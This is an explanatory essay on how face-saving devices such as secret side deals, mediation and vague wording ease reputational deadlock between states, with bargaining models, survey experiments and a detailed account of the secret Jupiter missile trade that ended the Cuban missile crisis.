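# Face-saving concessions, mediation and ambiguity as remedies for reputational deadlock

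## Why can backing down cost more than the thing in dispute?

A face-saving device is any arrangement that reduces the damage a concession does to a party's reputation without removing the concession. Diplomats use many, including secret side deals, mediators, court rulings, package deals that join several disputes, treaty wording vague enough for both sides to sign, and series of small conciliatory steps. They all address the same problem. Two governments may each prefer a settlement to a fight, and may even know roughly what the settlement would be, yet still fight because each expects that yielding would weaken its position in later disputes. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in crises between states, but firms, litigants and AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf can face it too.

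### Reputation, face and audience costs

Resolve is a party's willingness to bear costs rather than yield, and a reputation for resolve is what others believe about that willingness. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) treats reputation in general as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies, based on the actor's past behaviour. A party therefore cannot set its own reputation by announcing it, and one state can have several reputations for resolve at once, since different observers may have drawn different conclusions about it.

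Face is a related idea from the sociology of everyday encounters. Goffman (1982), in *Interaction Ritual*, observed that a person in company tends to act out a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that expresses a view of the situation. Face is the public standing a party claims for itself through such a line, and the party loses that standing when others see it submit. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether anyone else did. A face-saving device may therefore help a party even when most observers privately guess the truth, as long as they do not all know that the others have guessed it too.

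The economist Thomas Schelling gave face a more strategic meaning. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), he argued that the loss of face that mattered most to the United States in the Cold War was the loss of Soviet belief that it would keep its commitments in other places and later disputes. Because he saw commitments as interdependent, he thought a country could not surrender California and then persuade an opponent that Texas was off limits.

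Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalists still held after they lost the mainland, shows how this can trap a government. In Schelling's reading, the United States was committed to the island in 1958 but had no real wish to run risks for it, and might have been happier had the Communists taken it in 1949. Once Quemoy became an issue, however, American relations with Communist China were at stake, and the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, held that vacating it under duress would do the United States too much harm. Dulles could not end the commitment by declaring that the island did not matter, because a commitment that a declaration could undo would have been worthless in the first place. The Chinese Communists also kept up enough military pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat.

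Backing down can also hurt a leader at home. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down at any point. A leader who backs down after making a public threat suffers domestic political losses, called audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. In the model, once the crisis has begun, which side is more likely to back down depends on relative audience costs, and publicly observable military strength and interests have no direct effect. The side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

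Fearon saw a benefit in the domestic penalty for backing down: an adversary can learn something true about a leader from a threat that would be damaging to abandon. But the penalty also makes backing down more damaging for both leaders the longer they argue in public, and this is the part of the theory that matters for face-saving. Part of the penalty comes from worry about foreign opinion. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), a survey experiment on audience costs by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, quotes Fearon on the public's fear of an "international loss of credibility, face, or honor".

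### Who is watching

The observers who draw conclusions from a concession fall into four groups with different interests: the opponent, other rivals, allies and the conceding party's own public. Schelling considered the opponent the most important, writing that it would be bad if Europeans or Latin Americans thought the United States cowardly, and far worse if the Soviet leaders did.

Leaders often talk as if the wider audience mattered just as much. In October 1993, after eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia, President Clinton justified sending more troops by how leaving would look to others, few of whom had any stake in Somalia. In a speech quoted in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, he said that leaving would damage American credibility with "friends and allies", and that "aggressors, thugs, and terrorists" everywhere would conclude that killing Americans was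 the way to change American policy.

Allies watch whether a party will make sacrifices for them. Schelling retells how Rome declined to defend the Spanish town of Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys later asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, to side with them against Carthage, an elder advised them to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum.

A party's own public can block a deal that foreign observers would accept. Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, added this possibility to the standard bargaining model of war by having leaders weigh the costs of war against the "costs of peace", the political damage from signing an agreement that contains unpopular concessions to an enemy. Her main case is Colombia, where President Santos negotiated with the FARC guerrillas from 2012 to 2016 while his predecessor, Álvaro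 Uribe, campaigned against rewarding them. Voters narrowly rejected the agreement in a plebiscite. Much of the resistance came from hatred of the FARC rather than fear of looking weak, so the case is not purely one of lost reputation, but it shows that a concession can badly hurt a leader at home even when both negotiating teams want the deal.

### When no division of the prize is enough

Bargaining theory gives a precise account of how these losses can block a settlement. It starts from a puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys value, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to it. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can force a fight in which each has an even chance of winning the whole sum and each pays $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both are better off with any split that gives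 each side between $31 and $69. Fearon argued that, under quite weak assumptions, rational states cannot face a true deadlock, in which no agreement is better than war for both, though many scholars had assumed they could.

That conclusion holds when the parties care only about the prize and the losses from fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the odds are even, and each side loses 6 by fighting. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 to each, so even a settlement that leaves a party with nothing is better for it than fighting. Now suppose each side will also lose 8 in later disputes if others see it settle, because they will press harder on a party that has given ground. A share of 7 is then worth 7 − 8 = −1, the same as fighting. Both sides therefore need at least 7 of the 10, which is impossible. They fight and average −1 each, although an even split that nobody noticed would have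 given each of them 5. This is a reputational deadlock, in which both sides would prefer a settlement to fighting if they did not expect yielding to damage their reputations.

Suppose next that a face-saving device cuts one side's reputational loss from 8 to 2. That side will now accept as little as 1, while the other still needs at least 7. Deals are possible again, and all of them give the side without cover between 7 and 9. The extra share only compensates that side for the reputation it will lose, so the split is less unfair than it looks. If the side with cover gets 2 and the other gets 8, each ends up with 0 after reputational losses, which is 1 better than fighting.

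The general condition takes two lines. Let the prize be worth V, let side A win a fight with probability p, and write c for each side's cost of fighting and r for its reputational cost of settling. Side A accepts a share x, and side B the remainder, only if

x − r_A ≥ pV − c_A  and  (V − x) − r_B ≥ (1 − p)V − c_B.

Adding the two inequalities gives r_A + r_B ≤ c_A + c_B, so a deal can exist only if the combined reputational costs do not exceed the combined costs of fighting. In the example, the costs of fighting total 12, and the device lowers the reputational costs from 16 to 10. This opens a range of possible deals with a width of 2. The value of the prize does not appear in the inequality, so two governments can deadlock over an island that neither much wants.

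The condition takes its main assumptions from Fearon. The parties agree on the odds, they do not enjoy gambling, and they can divide the issue finely or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. The last assumption often fails for political reasons. Fearon remarks that when France and Prussia disputed which prince should take the Spanish throne, doubtless nobody thought of having the candidates alternate.

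Three more assumptions come in with the reputational costs, and each is a simplification.

- The example treats the loss of 8 as fixed whatever the terms, although a party that walks away with most of the prize will hardly look beaten.
- It supposes that fighting leaves reputations where they were. In the formal model of *Better Feared than Loved*, where rivals compete for the allegiance of a population, the more feared side may attack precisely because holding back would make it look weak. In such cases r has to stand for the whole gap between the reputation a party would have after settling and the one it would have after fighting.
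- The condition also counts only joint losses. If A's weakened reputation simply lets B win more from A next time, A's loss is B's gain and the two cancel in the sum. A deadlock needs losses that the opponent does not pocket, such as those a party suffers at the hands of other rivals or its own voters, or in future fights that leave both sides worse off.

### Why a concession looks like weakness

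As Fearon explains, leaders know their own willingness to fight better than anyone else does and have good reason to exaggerate it, since a party that seems ready to fight gets better terms. Observers therefore discount what a party says about its resolve and look at what it does.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much they should learn. Suppose observers put the chance that a party is resolute at 0.6. They think a resolute party would yield in a dispute of this kind with probability 0.1, and an irresolute one with probability 0.8. The party yields. The chance that it is resolute is now

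(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16.

After one concession, observers who thought the party was probably resolute now think it is probably weak. The damage comes from the gap between how often resolute parties yield (0.1) and how often weak ones do (0.8). If both yielded equally often, observers would learn nothing from a concession.

Face-saving devices narrow that gap. Suppose a device gives resolute parties a good enough reason to settle that they yield with probability 0.6. The same calculation then puts belief in the party's resolve at 0.36 / 0.68, or about 0.53, so the party loses very little by yielding. But irresolute parties like the device as well. The table shows how belief in a party's resolve changes as more irresolute parties use the device, and then as resolute parties begin to avoid it because they don't want to be associated with them.

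| Situation | Resolute party yields | Irresolute party yields | Belief after yielding | Belief after standing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Device available | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Irresolute parties use it more | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Resolute parties draw back | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The gap between the last two columns measures how much reputation a party loses by yielding rather than standing firm. The device cuts that gap from 0.71 to 0.22. When irresolute parties use it more, belief in a party's resolve after it yields falls only from 0.53 to 0.49, but the gap doubles to 0.44 because refusing the device is then good evidence of resolve. Once resolute parties draw back from using the device, it loses most of its protective effect.

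Dafoe and colleagues, who recommend Bayesian inference as the basic model of how reputations form, stress that these probabilities depend on what a community of observers expects. Their example is the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. If nobody thinks the American promise to defend Japan covers the islands, the United States would lose little by staying out of a fight over them. It would lose much more if people in China, Japan or even Latin America think the promise applies.

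Scholars disagree about how much reputations for resolve matter, and *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes a similar dispute over whether leaders really suffer for backing down and how anyone would know. Face-saving concessions, mediation and ambiguity depend only on leaders believing that they would suffer, because leaders who believe this will want cover for yielding even if they are wrong.

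### Four routes around the obstacle

The most direct remedy is to hide the concession, so that observers can't draw conclusions from it. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which both the threatening side and the threatened side have a domestic audience. In this model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective at making the other side give in, because secrecy protects the leader who does so from the consequences at home. The United States, for example, secretly traded away its Jupiter missiles in Turkey during the Cuban crisis of 1962. But a concession can't be hidden from the opponent who receives it, and the opponent is the observer Schelling worried about most.

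A party can also yield openly and give another reason for doing so, such as a mediator's proposal or a court's ruling. A resolute government might accept either one too, which is shown in the table as the change from 0.1 to 0.6.

Vague wording works earlier, by obscuring what was conceded, so observers cannot easily tell who gave way, or whether anyone did.

The remaining remedy is to make the concession mutual and small. In a package deal, each side gives something up, which makes it harder to single out a loser. In a series of reciprocal steps, each step is small enough that even a resolute party could take it, so going first is little evidence of weak resolve.

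## Do reasons and outside voices make backing down cheaper?

An excuse for yielding protects a party only if the people watching accept it. Psychologists have studied what people will give up to avoid looking weak, and political scientists have asked the public to judge leaders who give different reasons for backing down.

### Paying to avoid looking weak

The psychologist Bert Brown ran the classic laboratory study in 1968. Each participant bargained with an opponent who secretly followed Brown's instructions and systematically exploited the participant. An audience then told some participants that they looked foolish and weak, and told others that they looked good. *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971) reports that the humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating cost them money. The opponent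 had exploited both groups similarly, so the difference came from what the audience had told them.

That experiment leaves open whether people were repairing their image or just angry. Brown's 1970 follow-up studies had no opponent to punish. Participants could earn a large payment by performing an embarrassing task and describing their feelings in front of a panel, or a small one by writing an anonymous description. According to *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975), people gave up more money to stay out of sight when the panel was there to evaluate them than when it was not.

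Johnson tested how the same concern affects a response to a threat. Twenty male students each played a board game in which two "nations" raced for prizes. The best prize was worth 3,000 points and the next best 1,000. The opponent, a confederate of Johnson's, sent a note threatening to fine the student 3,000 points if he went for the best prize. Defiance made little sense because the fine would cancel the prize. To vary how much the students would care about looking weak, Johnson had either a male observer or an attractive female observer call out and plot every move. With the male observer, nine of the ten students gave way at once and the tenth did so later. With the female observer, only two gave way at once and four never did.

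The sample is tiny, and the observer's sex is a crude way to vary the need to save face. But the students' questionnaires suggest a mechanism. Those in front of the female observer thought the opponent less greedy and more foolish, and cared less about avoiding the fine. Johnson concluded that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in an economic contest, and he recommended delivering threats in private.

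However, an audience can also make people more willing to give up their position. In Druckman and Rozelle's own experiment, 196 students chose which position to defend in a debate about religion, and they could improve their chances of winning by arguing against what they believed. Students who expected an audience to evaluate their performance moved an average of 63% of the way towards the opposite view, compared with 49% for those who expected to debate in private. Those expecting an audience also saw the debate more as a contest that one side had to lose. They gave up more of their position because doing so helped them look like winners, and face-saving devices are meant to exploit this effect.

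### Freeing a rival to concede

Leaders sometimes make public threats because doing so makes it harder to back down. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) asked whether the opponent can make backing down easier again.

A government has a selfish reason to help its rival find an excuse to back down. If retreat would do the rival too much harm, the government must either give way itself or fight. If an excuse makes retreat less harmful, the rival is free to concede again. As in the earlier bargaining example, cover for one side can also leave the other with the larger share.

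Quek identified three ways an opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down. A counterthreat gives the leader's public a reason to fear the fight. Reassurance makes the fight seem less necessary. An appeal to a norm, such as non-interference in other countries' affairs, makes retreat look like respect for a principle. Quek showed experimentally that these strategies can reduce the penalty the public imposes on a leader who backs down. They can also reduce the damage people think a retreat does to their country's reputation, so the public is not just forgiving a leader it still thinks made the country look weak. The other side can therefore change audience costs even after a leader has made a threat.

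The counterthreat is the riskiest of the three. According to audience cost theory, a government that makes one in public makes its own retreat harder too, and if its rival does not back down, both may be stuck. Reassurance and appeals to a norm do not carry that risk.

### Threats, mediators and lost islands

Evidence from China gives a further reason for caution about threats. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, surveyed the Chinese public in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who did so while

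- promising economic sanctions instead of force,
- invoking China's "peaceful identity",
- pointing to what a conflict would cost China's development,
- accepting mediation by the United Nations, or
- giving way to American military threats.

The first four raised approval. Yielding to American threats pushed it below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston concluded that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats meant to make them back down may make it harder for them to do so.

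This seems to contradict Quek's finding that a counterthreat can help, and also seems hard to reconcile with a later experiment in Japan. In *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao (2025) asked 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021 to imagine that China had occupied one of the Senkaku islands and that their government had first talked tough and then backed down. Approval was 21% when the government gave no reason and 15 points higher when it cited a threat of war from China.

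One difference is who made the threat. In Quek's experiment and the Japanese one, it was the opponent in the dispute. In the Chinese one, it was the United States, although the dispute was with Japan. A public may find it more humiliating to give way to a powerful outsider that has taken the other side. National attitudes may also matter. Nguyen Cao expected the war threat to work partly because of Japan's strong anti-war sentiment. No single experiment has varied both the country and the source of the threat, so these explanations remain guesses.

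Results for the United Nations are much more consistent. Besides raising approval in China, its mediation added 14 points in Nguyen Cao's experiment. Mediation also added roughly 15 points, from about 45% to about 60%, in another Japanese experiment, by Kohama, Quek and Tago, in which China flew drones over the disputed territory but did not take any of it. An outside body seems to help about as much after a serious loss as after a lesser provocation, though support starts much lower after a serious loss. Nguyen Cao found a larger gain, of 21 points, when the government said it would take China to an international court. That was the only version in which the average respondent leaned, very slightly, towards approval. Suing may appeal partly because it is also a way of fighting back, and Nguyen Cao suggests that many respondents expected Japan to win.

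Giving a reason for backing down doesn't always help a leader. In Nguyen Cao's experiment, the threat of Chinese economic sanctions added one point, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Respondents may have thought an island was worth the economic loss, or remembered that Japan had coped with earlier Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports. In *Reneging on Alliances*, Quek, Souva and Xu (2023) found that excuses that work for abandoning a threat did not work for abandoning an ally, although the public was more forgiving when keeping the promise would have required large sacrifices.

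The most discouraging result comes from Taiwan, where a survey experiment found a backlash against de-escalation whatever justification the leader gave. In Japan, most justifications still helped after the loss of an island, so high stakes alone do not explain the backlash. But the dispute with China concerns Taiwan's own political future, and voters there may see a concession as the start of something much worse. If so, they need some assurance that the demands will stop, as well as a good reason for yielding once.

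### What a rival makes of the excuse

All these surveys measure how a leader's own public reacts, but a reputational deadlock often concerns a country's reputation with its opponent. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) examined both audiences in what they call a mirror experiment, based on the real dispute between China and Japan. They asked how a retreat affects a leader's support at home and the country's reputation among its own citizens and among outsiders. Strategies that reduced the loss of support at home also reduced the reputational damage that the leader's own public perceived, but they generally did not reduce the damage that outsiders perceived.

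The Bayesian account of reputation would predict this. Almost any government can say that it is backing down for the sake of peace or prosperity, and a weak one has more need to say so. Foreign observers therefore learn little from the excuse and still judge the government by its retreat. Domestic audiences may accept the excuse more readily because they would like to think well of their country. The mirror experiment also limits what we can conclude from Quek's result for the three strategies, since people who see less damage to their own country's reputation are describing how the retreat looks to its own citizens.

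A rival's statements can also weaken a government's justification at home for backing down. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, Quek and Koo (2024) tested "win frames", ways of presenting a retreat as a victory, during the trade war between China and the United States. Some of these frames persuaded Chinese respondents that their side had won, and made de-escalation less damaging to their government's public standing. But when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. A rival that wants a settlement may need to leave the other side's claim of victory unanswered.

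The two sides can also misjudge each other's gestures even when no one is trying to spoil them. Quek and colleagues ran paired surveys in Japan and China on official apologies for the war. Japanese respondents thought an apology more sincere than Chinese respondents did, but they also underestimated how willing the Chinese were to be conciliatory. A government that tests its wording only on its own citizens could therefore overestimate how sincere the apology will seem abroad and underestimate how willing the other public is to be conciliatory.

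The surveys have other limits. Respondents judge a leader they have just read about, usually based on one explanation that nobody disputes. As Nguyen Cao points out, real governments often give several reasons at once. They also face opposition politicians who call those reasons excuses. And a lower approval rating in a survey does not show that a leader would lose office.

### Do leaders really pay for backing down?

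Some scholars doubt that leaders suffer much for dropping a threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves to act. Voters cared more about whether a policy turned out well than about whether the leader had kept to it, and they found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises where the public had wanted a tough policy from the start.

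They also argue that leaders who do need to retreat have plenty of excuses. A leader can say that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a minor measure such as boycotting the Olympics has already carried the threat out. If the opponent cooperates, the leader has even better excuses, and can present the retreat as the result of a rule, as with the plebiscite that settled the status of the Saar, or as deference to a neutral party. Snyder and Borghard cite British prime minister Anthony Eden's deference to President Eisenhower over Suez as an example of the latter.

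If they are right, face-saving devices are still useful. Their objection concerns the extra penalty for breaking a threat. They accept that the public cares about national honour and the country's reputation for resolve, and they argue that it does so whether or not the leader has made a threat. A leader who has avoided making threats may therefore need cover for a concession just as much as one who has made them.

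The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly sceptical. In *Audience Costs* (2012), he examined great-power crises that ended without war and had a democracy on at least one side. He stressed that the theory works only if the adversary understands that a democratic leader would find it hard to give way. Fearon uses Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba as an example of a threat that should have bound a president. But Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

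Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had overlooked how far the theory had developed since 1994 and that many of his cases were unpersuasive. In a longer version of the reply, Slantchev also conceded to the critics that Fearon's original model assumes that audience costs exist and works out their effects, without specifying what would produce them.

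A more basic problem is that the historical record may consist mostly of crises in which audience costs were low. A leader who expects a heavy penalty for an empty threat will avoid making one, and an opponent who knows this may concede before any crisis begins. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, give this as a reason for using experiments instead. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader never made a threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat, and they expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader.

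The result shows that ordinary people on the threatened side can recognise a rival leader's trouble at home, which a government must do before it can consider relieving that trouble. It does not refute the sceptics, because Snyder and Borghard doubted whether authoritarian rulers understand democratic politics, and a sample of Americans provides little evidence about that. The similar results for dictators and elected leaders also count against Fearon's claim that democracies have an advantage in making credible threats.

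*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs statistically from data on real disputes, without using democracy as a stand-in. A free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and old rivalries affect their size. Higher audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because it can count on standing firm and making the other side yield. Yet the model implies that larger audience costs would produce more peace overall, since they also discourage potential opponents from starting disputes. By the same reasoning, an excuse that every government knew it could use would make starting a dispute less risky, and might lead to more of them. An unexpected excuse, found only after a crisis had begun, would help both sides back down without encouraging more disputes.

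## How did a secret missile trade help end the Cuban crisis?

A partly secret bargain gave both sides a face-saving way out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. President Kennedy publicly demanded the removal of the missiles and blockaded the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them, apparently in return only for a promise that the United States would not invade. Six months later the United States took down its last Jupiter missile in Turkey, and for decades American officials denied that this was part of a deal.

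### Two answers to two letters

In a private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev implied that a promise not to invade Cuba would be enough to settle the crisis. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. American officials saw this as an ominous hardening of his position, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

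Kennedy objected less to giving up the Jupiter missiles than to being seen giving them up. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, an official outline of the crisis records, shows that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had advised Kennedy by 20 October that he would probably have to accept the withdrawal of American missiles from southern Europe. But voters and NATO allies would have seen an open trade as a concession to blackmail.

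On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy therefore sent two answers. In a formal letter, he accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first message. His brother Robert, the Attorney General, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and gave him the rest of the offer orally.

In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that Kennedy began by warning him of the danger of escalation. Kennedy said that forces in Cuba had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane, that the American military wanted to return fire, and that a chain reaction would be hard to stop. He said the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union halted work on the bases and made the weapons unusable under international control.

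Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. But the president could say nothing publicly about removing them, he said, because NATO's council had formally approved the bases and a unilateral American announcement would damage the alliance. Kennedy added that the United States would need four to five months to remove the missiles.

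Robert Kennedy wanted a reply within a day but called this a request, not an ultimatum, which allowed Khrushchev to meet a deadline without admitting he had one. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, think Kennedy chose the word "request" to avoid provoking Moscow.

Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, gave the Secretary of State a different account of the discussion about the missiles in Turkey. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be no quid pro quo and that NATO would have to decide. Someone crossed out by hand the sentence that mentioned "four or five months".

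McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later explained how officials could deny a deal and still expect the missiles to go. Robert Kennedy's instructions were to say that the president was determined to remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over, but that any Soviet reference to this assurance would void it.

### The letter that went back

Khrushchev did not mention the missile trade in public. His message of 28 October, quoted in a State Department document, gave Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba as the reason for dismantling the bases. In private, he tried to get the rest of the bargain on paper. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) explained that he had left Turkey out of the public message at Kennedy's request, but that all his proposals took Kennedy's agreement on the Jupiters into account.

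Dobrynin delivered this confidential letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy studied it overnight and returned it the next day. He wrote in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he had called the letter misleading and repeated that there could be no deal over Turkey. According to his account, Dobrynin said he understood.

Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry*, told Moscow nearly the opposite. He reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding more than once and refused only to put it in writing, saying that such letters might surface one day and do irreparable harm to his political career. Kennedy offered his word instead, and recalled that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Dobrynin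 took the letter back without waiting for instructions, reasoning that refusing to take it would weaken the assurances he had just received.

Both men had reasons to slant their reports. Robert Kennedy was leaving a record that denied a trade, while Dobrynin was showing his superiors that he had secured one. Later evidence favours Dobrynin's account. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that the original diary had explicitly described the Jupiter missiles as part of the deal.

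### Taking down the Jupiters

Kennedy could hide why he was removing the missiles but not the removal itself, because Turkey had agreed to host them and would have to agree to let them go. Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) names only nine American officials who knew of the deal, including the two Kennedys. Others heard that the United States was modernising NATO's forces by replacing obsolete Jupiters with submarine-launched Polaris missiles in the Mediterranean. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed the Jupiters in Italy, but the United States removed those too, because removing them only from Turkey would have been conspicuous.

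Italy agreed in principle in January 1963, and the United States also offered to replace its old Corporal missiles with newer Sergeants. The explanation did not convince everyone. When Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month, almost everyone he talked to believed Washington had made a deal with Moscow. Some thought the 1 April deadline was a clue.

Turkey was harder to persuade. Its foreign minister accepted the change, but its generals, who had the final word, were reluctant. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how an American general, Robert Wood, went to Ankara in March and won them over. A White House decision to reverse planned cuts in military aid helped him. The United States also promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir, partly because Turks found a weapon hidden at sea less reassuring than one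 on their own soil.

The State Department told its embassies to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. Officials were not to help the press photograph the dismantling, but they were also not to stop people from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery might attract attention.

Dismantling of the Jupiter missiles began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April. The last one in Turkey came down on 24 April, about four weeks after Robert Kennedy's five-month timeframe had ended. Nash (1997), in *The other missiles of October*, found that many major American newspapers treated the change as a replacement of old missiles, and that only a handful of observers accused President Kennedy of a secret trade.

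### What the secret did for each leader

Secrecy kept Kennedy from being seen to trade away an ally's missiles under threat, but it could not protect his reputation with Khrushchev, who knew exactly what he had conceded. Nash argues that Kennedy insisted on secrecy because he feared for American credibility, but that by this stage he was more concerned about credibility with Turkey and the other allies than with the Soviet Union. Schelling had ranked credibility with the Soviet Union above credibility with the allies.

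Khrushchev gained less. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy thought it would help Khrushchev to be able to tell his colleagues on the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the missiles would be coming out of Turkey. But Khrushchev could not tell anyone else, so the rest of the world thought he had withdrawn his missiles for only a promise. Hiding Kennedy's concession made Khrushchev's look larger than it was. His ally Fidel Castro felt betrayed. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* quotes Castro recalling the humiliation of being treated as "some type of game token".

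How much the Jupiters affected Khrushchev's decision is uncertain. In his confidential letter he linked all his proposals to them, but he wrote it partly to hold Kennedy to the promise, and on 26 October he had implied that he would settle for less. In his memoirs he called the promise "symbolic" because the Jupiters were already obsolete.

Historians also dispute what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had insisted on an open trade. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that Kennedy had privately made a hedged promise, but could not tell from the documents whether Kennedy would have yielded in public or invaded. Critics accused Kennedy of brinkmanship for leaving Khrushchev to choose between humiliation and a possible nuclear war. Rusk later described a fallback plan, never used, for the United Nations to propose the trade, which suggests that Kennedy had not ruled out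 an open trade.

Kennedy's own administration had installed the Jupiters in Turkey. In June 1961, officials advised him that cancelling the deployment might look weak after Khrushchev's hard line at the Vienna summit. In August 1962 Kennedy asked what could be done to get the missiles out, but Bernstein found no order to remove them. His account corrected a more flattering story, in which Kennedy had ordered them out before the crisis and was dismayed to learn that they were still there. Concern for reputation had helped put the missiles in Turkey, and it later made them difficult to remove openly.

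### Why a weaker threat can work as well

Kurizaki's model of "efficient secrecy" explains more generally why leaders bargain in private. Both leaders in the model answer to a domestic audience, so a public threat is more believable but also harder for the other leader to give in to.

Some invented numbers show how these effects can cancel out. Suppose one government demands something that another values at 10, and the target would lose 20 in a war. If the threat is public, the target is certain it is serious. By yielding, the target would lose the 10, plus another 8 in domestic political damage. Since 18 is less than 20, it yields.

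Suppose the leader makes the same threat privately. The leader could then drop it without embarrassment, so the target sees only a 60% chance that it is serious. The target's expected loss from resisting falls to 0.6 × 20 = 12. But its public would not know that it had given in, so it would now lose only 10 by yielding, and it yields again.

Let V be the value of what the target would give up, a its domestic loss from yielding in public, W its loss from war, and q the chance that the threat is serious. The target yields to a public threat if qW is greater than V + a, and to a private one if qW is greater than V. In the example, the target must be more than 90% sure that a public threat is serious, but only more than 50% sure of a private one. Kurizaki's full model is a game in which both sides choose strategically, but this arithmetic shows the trade-off.

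It also shows when private threats fail:

- The target may doubt the threat too much. If it saw only a 40% chance of war, resisting would have an expected cost of 8, and it would refuse to give up something worth 10.
- The target's leader may have little to fear at home. Privacy then makes the threat less credible without making it any easier to yield.
- The secret may leak. With an even chance of exposure, the target would expect to lose another 4 at home. Yielding would cost 14 and resisting 12, so a threat that worked under reliable secrecy would now fail.

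Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada. Cuba fits the model only in part, because Kennedy had already made his main demand in public and Khrushchev's retreat was visible to everyone. Private talks could only soften the final deadline. In Cuba, Kennedy gained most from conceding in private, although he was the one who had made the public threat.

### Why Khrushchev could rely on an unwritten promise

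A secret promise is easier for a president to break, because voters cannot punish him for it. Khrushchev also had to act first, since Kennedy wanted the Cuban bases dealt with at once but gave himself months to remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing, which suggests that he saw the risk.

Khrushchev had some protection, because he would have much less reason to keep the deal secret if Kennedy broke his promise. While Kennedy kept it, both leaders had reason to stay quiet, since Soviet disclosure would cancel the promise. Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin how much a written record could harm him. But his refusal to exchange letters also made any accusation easier to deny, so Khrushchev could not rely on the threat of exposure alone.

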